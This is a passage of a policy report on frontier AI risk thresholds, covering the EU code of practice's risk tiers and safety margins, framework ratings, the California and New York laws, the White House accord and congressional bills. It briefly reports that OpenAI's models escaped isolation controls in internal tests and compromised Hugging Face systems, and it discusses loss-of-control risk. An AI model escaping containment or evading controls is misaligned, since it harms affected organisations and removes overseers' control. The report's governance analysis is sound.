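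Critics saw the declaration as a sign that the company should slow down. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same.

Anthropic's precautionary activation in 2025 had a more definite result than its declaration in 2026, even though the company was less sure in 2025 that it had crossed the threshold. In 2025, it had already decided which safeguards the threshold required and which releases depended on them. In 2026, it had a list of projects, but no step had to wait for those projects.

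### Safety cases for training

Another approach is to require a developer to argue that it is safe to go ahead, whether or not a test has shown a danger. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls such an argument a safety case. It explains, in an organised and defensible way, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 apply them to training, the earliest of the five steps.

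When the evidence is unclear, a developer can usually continue under a fixed trigger but has a reason to wait under a safety case. Before a large training run, for example, a developer using a safety case might argue that the new model will probably be only slightly more capable than the last, that it will test the model at set points, and that its security would contain the model if the forecast were wrong. It could also state which results would make it stop. A reviewer could then ask whether the developer's security would still contain a model much more capable than expected.

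Such an argument can address dangers that no threshold covers, and it can account for the quality of the safeguards. But it is harder to make for training than for release, because the model does not exist yet. The developer has to rely on forecasts and earlier models, and may not know which abilities will appear. A long argument also makes it easier for a company to persuade itself that a system is safe. Lehane writes that OpenAI will slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard", but the company still decides what is sufficient.

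Anthropic's recommendations for the industry combine the two approaches, using a threshold to determine when a developer must make a strong argument for safety. The company concedes that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument good enough, and thinks third parties should ultimately judge. A standard could do the same for training by using a simple measurement to determine which runs need a safety case. Those runs could not continue until an independent reviewer had accepted the safety case.

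## Acceptance criteria in the EU code of practice

In the EU, a company that decides its own model is safe enough now has to justify that decision to a regulator. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most advanced general-purpose models. On 10 July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that gives them one way to do this. Its safety chapter requires each company to set its own measurable limits in advance and not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable.

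### A voluntary way to show compliance

The Act's duties are compulsory, but the code is voluntary. The European Commission explains in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that companies that sign the code can show they comply with the Act by following it, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. Companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues add in the text of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. It also doesn't bring the presumption of conformity that an official European standard would.

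The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The experts who led the drafting said in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have such models. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold or make it easier to contest.

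The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others build smaller or specialised models, so the safety chapter probably doesn't affect them. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, are not on the list. Several of these absent companies have published the weights of their models, so recalling those models would not work. The Act still applies to the absent companies if they offer models with systemic risk in the EU, but the regulator has no agreed procedure to hold them to.

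### From a test score to a decision

A company that follows the safety chapter first writes a framework, which explains how it will assess and manage systemic risks. It gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, unredacted access to the framework. The company must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. It must also search for others. For each risk, it writes scenarios, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.

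The company then needs criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable. For the four named risks, these must include risk tiers, which are predefined levels with consequences attached. Each tier must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the company may add other measures, such as an estimate of the risk. At least one tier must be above the one the model has reached.

Under the code, a company whose model reaches the top risk tier must define another tier above it. Without this rule, a company could leave its higher tiers undefined, as Anthropic largely did for years with its higher safety levels. The company must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, which gives the AI Office some warning.

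When the company compares its model with the tiers, it must include a safety margin that accounts for possible errors in the tests, later improvements in the model, and ways around the safeguards.

Suppose a company bases its cyber tiers on the 32-step simulated attack that Anterola and colleagues proposed as a common test (the tiers and results are invented). Tier 1 starts at an average of 10 completed steps, tier 2 at 20 and tier 3 at 30. The company's new model averages 18. Criminals with better tools might get it to complete another four steps, so the company treats the score as 22 and applies the safeguards for tier 2.

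Tier 2 requires filters that stop at least 90 per cent of harmful requests. In testing, the filters stop 93 per cent, but the company subtracts five percentage points to allow for undiscovered ways around them. That leaves 88 per cent, so the company has to improve the filters and reassess the risk before releasing the model. Without the margins, the model would have stayed in tier 1 and been released without these filters.

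The code allows a company to continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it has to fix the problem before proceeding. This may mean keeping the model off the market, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling a model already on sale. The company must also add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment.

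Unlike OpenAI's framework, these rules contain no exception for a company whose rival has released a similar model without safeguards. A company might try to write such an exception into its own criteria, but it would have to explain to the AI Office why the resulting risk was acceptable. The code does make one allowance for what is already available, exempting a company from the chapter's rules on protecting a model from theft if anyone can download a more capable one.

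The rule on development is probably weaker in practice than the rule on sales. A company must complete the full assessment before it puts a model on the market, but during training it can rely on lighter tests, such as automated ones, at points it chooses. It could therefore train a dangerous model for months before a full assessment was due, unless a lighter test found signs of danger.

Before the model goes on the market, the company must also write a report for the AI Office. The report must give a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins, and describe the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also explain how the company decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced the decision. The company supplies its test results with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the regulator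 can see some of what the model did.

### What the code fixes and what the company chooses

| Part of the procedure | What the code fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | The four named risks, plus any others the company identifies | How to search for other risks |
| Tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, at least one not yet reached | The tests, the scores and the number of tiers |
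| Risk estimate | Must cover probability and severity | Whether to use words, bands or numbers |
| Safety margin | Must allow for errors, changes and failing safeguards | The size of the margin |
| Acceptance | Each risk and the overall risk from the model must be acceptable | What counts as acceptable, with reasons |
| Unacceptable risk | No proceeding until the company has reduced and reassessed the risk | Which safeguards and restrictions to use |

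A second company could test the same model, set tier 2 at 28 steps and use a margin of one step. The model's score would then count as 19, well below tier 2, and the company could release it without the filters. Both companies' tiers are measurable, so the difference lies in how well each company can justify its choice. The code requires companies to explain how their tiers *ensure* that the risk is acceptable, which is a demanding standard if the AI Office enforces it literally.

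The procedure does not specify how much harm is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues give "moderate" and "critical" as examples of possible risk estimates, and a company could call a moderate risk acceptable without stating how many deaths a year "moderate" means. The ISO standards leave the same question open, but under the code the company has to give its answer to a regulator, which can reject it.

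The code gives the AI Office some grounds for bringing companies' risk limits closer together. A company's framework must be, and remain, at least "state of the art", so if one company develops a better method of setting tiers, the AI Office could expect others to catch up. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that science cannot yet fully assess. These provisions could gradually bring the limits closer, but a common minimum threshold would do it more quickly and predictably.

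The procedure also leaves out the combined risk from all companies, which could be too high even if each company's own risk is acceptable. Only a regulator that sees all their reports could add up the risks, and that would be hard if one company gave a probability and another wrote "moderate".

### The third draft and the Oxford workshop

The code already included risk tiers before the last round of drafting. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) cites the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from March, as explicitly calling for them. The final text kept the tiers and made capabilities the only element that every tier must include.

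*Risk Tiers* came out of a workshop at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where experts from government, industry, universities and civil society met to begin work on a "gold standard" for tiers. The initiative published the results in June 2025, a month before the final code. Participants wanted tiers based on expected harm, with the safeguards for each tier specified in advance.

The memo illustrates this with a grid of probability and severity. A company might accept an 85 per cent chance of a minor harm and a 1 per cent chance of a serious one, but reject them if the chances rose to 95 per cent and 5 per cent. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough, the company should use scenarios instead. The top tier would be a full disaster, and lower tiers would be partial versions of it. Tiers based on capabilities are the last resort, for risks that scenarios cannot describe.

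The code requires companies to define their risk tiers by model capabilities and lets them add estimates of risk. Outsiders can check capabilities more easily than those estimates, but a company can choose a test score without deciding how much harm the score is supposed to prevent. The code permits companies to derive their capability thresholds from a stated tolerance for risk, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, but does not require it. A revision could ask each company to publish the harm that each tier is meant to prevent, even if the AI Office continued to check only the capabilities.

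Workshop participants considered cyber risk the best risk to quantify first. Organisations already report many attacks, and minor harms will probably appear before major ones, since models will be able to break into weak systems first. Estimates could therefore improve with experience. Estimates of loss-of-control risk could not improve in the same way, because the possible outcomes vary enormously.

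*Risk Tiers* was also more specific about the safety margin, which it called a buffer. It said the buffer should depend on how inaccurate the measurements are and should grow as a model moves up the tiers. A company that wants to reduce the buffer should need stronger evidence at the higher tiers. In the hypothetical cyber example, a four-step margin might be enough for tier 1 but not for tier 3, where a mistake could do far more harm. The code requires an appropriate margin but does not require it to increase with the danger.

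A model can also move into a higher tier without changing. If someone discovers a new way to get around its restrictions, or a skilled group of attackers appears, the risk rises even though the model's test scores stay the same. Workshop participants wanted companies to reassess released models when this happens. The code has a similar aim and requires companies to monitor models after release, but tiers based only on capabilities would not reflect the increased risk. The company would have to notice it when judging whether its safeguards still worked.

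Participants did not settle who should choose the safeguards. One option was to give each company a risk budget and let it choose any measures that kept risk within it. The other was for a regulator to require particular measures at each tier, whatever they cost. A risk budget encourages companies to find cheaper protections, but it only works if somebody can measure how much each protection reduces risk. Until that is possible, fixed requirements make more sense for basic measures that every leading company needs, such as protection against theft of model weights. The code is closer to the risk-budget approach, but it lists security measures and requires a company that departs from them to achieve the same objectives another way.

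According to the memo, public deliberation and governments, not private companies, should determine how much risk is acceptable. The code does not adopt this approach. It has each company describe whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions, and a company can answer that they don't.

### How company frameworks score

Two organisations have compared companies' published frameworks with criteria like these. For SaferAI, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The groups counted equally, and the researchers weighted the criteria within each group by how important they judged them. A company scored 0 per cent on a criterion if its framework did not mention the subject and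 100 per cent if it met the highest standard.

| Company | Overall score | Risk analysis and evaluation | Signed the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | No |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | Yes (as Google) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | Yes |
| xAI | 16% | 21% | Safety chapter only |
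| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | No |
| Magic | 11% | 14% | No |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% | Yes |

The median score was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by borrowing from each other. Companies that signed the code appear at both the top and the bottom of the table.

Meta scored highest on setting a risk tolerance, at 22 per cent. No company stated a tolerance that combined probability and severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, but did not say what chance of such harm it would accept. xAI's figure for misuse was lower, at more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage. No company set a measurable limit on how often its protections against misuse could fail, such as requiring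 that attempts to bypass them succeed less than 1 per cent of the time.

A company with a low score may still comply with the code. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from the framework by Campos and colleagues, which starts with a numerical tolerance that the code does not require. A company with precise capability tiers but no stated tolerance could therefore satisfy the code on that point and still do badly in the rating. The criteria are also deliberately ambitious because they draw on industries that have managed serious risks for decades.

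Some of the findings point to possible problems under the code. Google DeepMind's framework described its thresholds for misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as exploratory. It added that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". Loss of control is one of the four risks for which the code requires tiers, so Google would need firmer criteria to comply. Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, and its EU framework would need one. Both companies may have addressed these gaps in other documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, which the rating did not cover.

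The Future of Life Institute compared eight companies directly with the code's measure on acceptance criteria, using frameworks published up to September 2025. It found no public framework for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Z.ai had promised one at the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta mostly described their thresholds in words. Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related capabilities that would concern it but shared it only with selected organisations, so its thresholds may have been easier to measure than outsiders could tell.

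xAI was the exception, with numerical thresholds. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These are easy to check, but the institute found that they were not connected to any particular scenario of harm or to any safeguards. They also measure how a model behaves, not what it can do. A model that knew how to make a nerve agent and refused to explain would pass, although somebody who got around the refusals would receive expert help. xAI's limits are therefore measurable but, on their own, probably don't meet the code's requirement that tiers be based on capabilities.

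Neither comparison measures what companies do in practice. A company with careful staff but a short public document will score lower than its practice deserves, and one that makes detailed promises and ignores them will score too high. For example, xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, but it released Grok 4 without the accompanying safety document. The SaferAI rating also gives credit for having a threshold without judging whether it is low enough, so a company could improve its score by adding a precise threshold that no model will reach for ten years.

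The scores also depend on the raters' judgement. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check them. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Companies have since revised several of the documents. The rating covers Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company made its promise to pause conditional on its rivals, so its first place is weak evidence about the policy in force in December 2026.

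### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can obtain information that the raters could not. Since 2 August 2026, it has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and it can demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million.

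SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that enforcement begins a year later for models already on the market when the rules took effect in August 2025. This makes little difference at the frontier, because companies have since replaced most of those models.

The Office quickly used its powers to request information. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent the first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for companies whose models pose systemic risk. Dozens of companies received requests, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). The requests followed several cybersecurity incidents at leading AI laboratories. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, they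 covered security, safety and copyright, and the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies.

On 11 September, a journalist asked the Commission about incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The code asks companies to take the same steps when a risk is unacceptable. The Commission can therefore impose these steps even if a company's own criteria would have let the model stay on sale. It has not said what level of risk would lead it to do so.

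The AI Office's ability to examine the companies' reasoning in detail depends partly on its staff. The drafters of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes some outside help, including a panel of 60 independent experts and a secure channel for whistleblowers. Whistleblowers may matter most for acceptance criteria, because an employee can reveal that a company changed a tier after seeing its model's results.

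Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that companies still partly define the key terms of the rules the EU AI Office enforces. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and the Office cannot easily compare their decisions. Martino Lena proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without telling companies what to choose.

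The code already requires companies to report some of this, including their safety margins and how they decided to proceed. The classification would add a common format, so the Office could quickly see that one company had used a margin of four steps and another a margin of one. This would be useful, but the Office still could not tell from the classification which margin was large enough.

The European Commission has started to publish interpretations of the code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risks and includes a detailed checklist. The guidance could draw on established practice in other industries. Its subject, governance, also had the highest best-available score in the SaferAI rating, at 75 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for analysing and evaluating risk.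 The Commission does not appear to have published similar guidance on tiers and safety margins, where companies have fewer good examples to follow and more freedom to choose.

The July 2025 text also appears to be unchanged. Its drafters recommended a review about every two years, which would put the first one in mid-2027. They also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime and to be able to make emergency changes in rare cases. By the first review, the Office should have read enough reports to know how far apart the companies' tiers are. It could use those reports to propose a minimum score and margin for at least one risk. Cyber would be the obvious choice, since several companies already use similar tests.

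## Thresholds in US laws, bills and joint commitments

California and New York require large AI developers to write and publish their own thresholds. Neither law sets a level of capability or risk that every model must stay below, and neither requires a state agency to approve a developer's thresholds. Several bills in Congress would give the federal government more control, but none had become law by early December 2026. For now, the White House relies mainly on voluntary commitments.

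### The California and New York laws

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, and how it decides whether those safeguards are adequate.

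The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the Act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

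This definition only determines which harms a framework has to cover. It sets no maximum probability for them, so it is not a risk tolerance. A developer could release its model whether it put the chance of such an incident at 1 in 100 a year or 1 in 10,000, provided it followed its own framework. Like any limit on single events, the definition also leaves out harm spread over many smaller incidents.

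California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow its own framework. This makes a published threshold legally enforceable, but the penalty is small compared with the EU's maximum of 3 per cent of turnover, which would be $600 million for a company with $20 billion in revenue. California's law also sets no common limit. If one company promises to withhold a model at a certain test score and another promises only to review it, the state can enforce each promise but can't require the second company to match the first.

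New York's legislature originally passed a stricter rule. Its RAISE Act would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. "Unreasonable" would have been hard to define, but a court could have ruled against a release even if the developer had followed its own framework. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, including its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The amended law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

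### How detailed a framework should be

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the reasoning behind SB 53. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California therefore lets companies design their own risk management, since they have much of the technical expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check. Singer and colleagues expect this evidence to inform later laws. They note that SB 53 has already inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. They also list the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

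A law that penalises companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write vague ones, because the state can only punish a breach it can identify. For example, one company might promise not to release a model that completes a simulated cyberattack in more than one of ten attempts, while another promises "appropriate safeguards" for models with "significant" cyber abilities. If each then releases a model that succeeds three times in ten, the first has clearly broken its promise and may be fined, but the second can argue that its safeguards were appropriate.

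Companies can also change their frameworks. SB 53 requires a developer to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The first company could therefore raise its limit to three successes in ten before the release and still comply, as long as it published and justified the change. Some freedom to revise is useful. For example, Anthropic made its threshold for novel weapons clearer by rewording it. But the law only makes revisions public, so California can't block one that a company makes for its own convenience.

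More detail also has drawbacks. A company that names a test in its framework may keep using it after models have learned to pass it easily, and a precise account of safeguards could help attackers. The Act allows companies to redact some information for security reasons. A sensible minimum would be to specify, for each threshold, the actor, the test, the result that counts as crossing it, and the safeguards that follow. The company would still set the numbers, but the attorney general could check whether it had complied with them.

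A company can also write a thorough document without making its model safe. METR (2025) published a sample framework with risk tiers and example wording that any developer may copy. The sample draws on the EU code and, to a lesser extent, on SB 53. METR warned that it did not believe the sample "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The sample can still show developers what to cover, but a regulator that checked only that every heading was present would learn little about the risk.

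European rules may make American frameworks more precise. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, has risk tiers for the four risks named in the EU code. If a company uses the same published tiers to comply with SB 53, California can penalise it for ignoring them, even though the state never required them.

### Hazard levels set by government

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the government set the levels. It objects that companies now decide for themselves which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. The document names no author and refers to no bill, so it amounts to a policy outline.

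Under the proposal, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would work with the Department of Energy's laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies. Within six months, they would publish a scale of hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards at each level. They would test the scale against real incidents. Federal examiners working inside the companies would have full access to models and facilities and check whether the safeguards matched each model's level.

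The document cites two precedents, the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. These show why a shared scale is useful, since a laboratory working with a dangerous virus can't declare its own locks adequate just by writing a policy about them. But the department can sort nuclear facilities partly by how much radioactive material they hold, and nobody can measure a model's ability to help a novice make a weapon as directly as an inspector can measure that material. Developers also still lack a shared test for biology.

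Six months is therefore probably enough for a first version of the cyber levels but too little for reliable biological ones. But the agencies have an important advantage over companies because they know more about real weapons programmes and can use classified information. They could start with the safeguards for each level and provisional tests, then replace the tests as better ones appear.

The outline is also unclear about what would happen if a company couldn't provide the required safeguards. It gives examiners access but does not state that they could stop training or block a release. Its penalties section concerns AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, where companies could face civil liability for concealing serious risks or recklessly ignoring warning signs. A bill based on the proposal would need a similar penalty for civilian models and a rule that work stops until the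 safeguards are ready.

### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Amazon and Microsoft, which have both signed the EU code, did not sign. Trump published the commitment as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.

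The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also has to ensure that they don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
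- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes the same check of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the other layers.

None of these layers includes a threshold or a commitment to publish one. The accord is weaker in this respect than the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which each company promised to publish its own thresholds. It is stronger on auditing, but an auditor who checks whether controls work "as intended" does not judge whether the company's intention is adequate. If a company designs its controls to take effect only when a model can already break into a bank, the auditor can truthfully report that they work as intended.

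Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government has announced no way to enforce the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described them as a start. Duball also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the risks. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) considers the move towards self-regulation in many ways a positive step, though one that leaves other questions of frontier AI governance unanswered.

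The accord has had some practical effect. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. These auditors could make the accord more useful by reporting where each company has set its limits as well as whether its controls work.

The administration has a separate framework for reviewing frontier models, which it had not published when a group of organisations wrote to it in September. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs to see the framework while it drafts its own rules, and that the public must be able to oversee the government's reviews. Secrecy may be justified for particular test questions, since publishing them could help attackers or let developers train for the test. It is harder to justify for the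 level of risk at which the government would object to a release, because neither voters nor developers planning their safeguards would know the limit.

### Bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare three bills that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and give the government power to block dangerous ones. The bills differ in whether a model would have to meet a government standard.

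| Bill | Lead sponsors | Who tests the models | Rule for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent organisations | Each advanced model needs approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

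The SAFE AI Act comes closest to putting a common threshold into law, although the government would still have to write the standards. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research. CAISI would face the same measurement problem METR had at Anthropic, where the result depended on the method of analysis. A company close to its bound would dispute the method, so CAISI would have to choose one in advance.

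The SAFE AI Act's timing is another weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would not begin for 18 months. Until then, the Secretary would have to decide which models were too dangerous without the standards meant to guide that decision.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. A Senate draft from September would have done so, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft also included a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Replacing SB 53 with a demanding federal limit could improve safety, but a vague duty might remove the published thresholds and put little in their place.

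Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, as Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. A ban avoids arguments over which safeguards are good enough, but it needs a definition of superintelligence that developers can apply before they build it. Such a definition is hard to write because general capability is hard to measure.

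### What OpenAI and Anthropic propose

On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules based on models' capabilities. Lehane proposed common testing, independent assessments, incident reports and shared measures of progress towards self-improving AI. The rules would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories building the most capable systems. Until Congress acts, OpenAI wants states to adopt similar laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism".

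Lehane also calls for "shared safety bars" for when development should slow or stop, but does not say where to set them. OpenAI's later proposal for common limits based on perplexity and other measurements did not set the first limit either. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* focuses on cybersecurity and promises concrete proposals on pacing soon.

One of OpenAI's more specific requests is that developers be required to notify victims promptly when a model gets around another organisation's security and materially accesses, alters or destroys its protected systems or confidential information. During internal tests in 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The notification trigger is easier to apply than the 50-person definition because it concerns something that has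 already happened. It also makes sense to require notice after incidents far smaller than a catastrophe and to reserve the power to stop a model for much greater danger.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules. It points out that required pre-release testing would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It also questions whether private assessors are the best choice. There are roughly five frontier laboratories, so the government might be able to test their models itself, faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The blueprint supports liability for severe harms, but only as a general principle.

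Anthropic proposed a federal bill in October. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reports that the bill sets the threshold at more than 50 people facing death or serious injury, or $1 billion in damage. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* adds that the Commerce Department would effectively be the only agency able to stop a model. The figures match those in the state laws, so Anthropic did not invent a lenient definition for its own bill. But they matter more in this bill because they would help determine when the government could stop a model. The government would also need to know how probable the harm had to be.

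In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and outlined legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A laboratory would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

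The waiting period is unusual because it would apply even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. The wait would give evaluators time to find problems before the model contributed to its successor. But the law would have to define "much stronger", and a developer could try to avoid the wait by making several small improvements instead of a large one. The law could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor.

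### The objection that the rules protect incumbents

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026). Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Established AI companies could benefit from strict rules because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. If assessments, outside tests and resident evaluators cost $50 million a year, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $500 million would spend 10 per cent.

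Lehane replies that the rules should cover only the leading laboratories, not startups, and that a federal framework should avoid restricting open models in general, most of which compete on cost and control rather than on being the most capable. This answers the objection for a small firm with a modest model, but not for a firm about to catch up with the leaders, because the costs would begin just as it became a serious competitor.

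That firm's model would also be as dangerous as the leaders' models by then. A pathogen designed with a startup's help is no less deadly, so there is little reason to give the startup a weaker limit. The government can make compliance cheaper without changing the limit. For example, it could test models itself, as the Institute for Security and Technology suggests it might, and not charge smaller developers for the tests.

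Lehane also argues that the leading laboratories already set most of their own rules, and that democratically accountable standards would reduce their power. This is a good argument against leaving things as they are, because the companies that signed the Joint Commitment are incumbents and still choose their own thresholds under it. Rejecting legislation because large companies support it would leave those companies in charge of the limits.

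The industry's influence could also make the rules too weak. A company that helps to write a threshold has an incentive to choose one that its safeguards already satisfy, so lawmakers should examine how a proposed rule would affect its sponsor. Amodei's waiting period would disadvantage Anthropic and might let slower rivals catch up, so it would be a poor way to protect an incumbent. Lawmakers should be much more suspicious of a threshold that every leading company already meets, combined with expensive paperwork for new entrants.

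## Consensus standards and the obstacles to agreement

California and the EU let each developer write its own thresholds. A standards body could write one set for everyone, but only if most of the interested parties accept it, including the companies it would restrict. Several organisations began work on frontier AI standards in 2026. Most of what they have announced concerns how to test models and manage risk, rather than how much risk is acceptable.

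### How a consensus standard is made

Consensus in a standards body means general agreement, with no major interest group still opposed on an important point, but it need not be unanimous. In ISO and its electrical counterpart, IEC, each country votes through a national body such as BSI. The countries on a committee first vote on whether to start a project. Their experts then write drafts, and the national bodies send comments. The drafting group must consider every comment but may reject any of them.

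An international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the participating countries that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 35 countries voted, nine could block it. ISO ignores negative votes submitted without technical reasons, so a country that wants to protect a national company has to find a technical objection.

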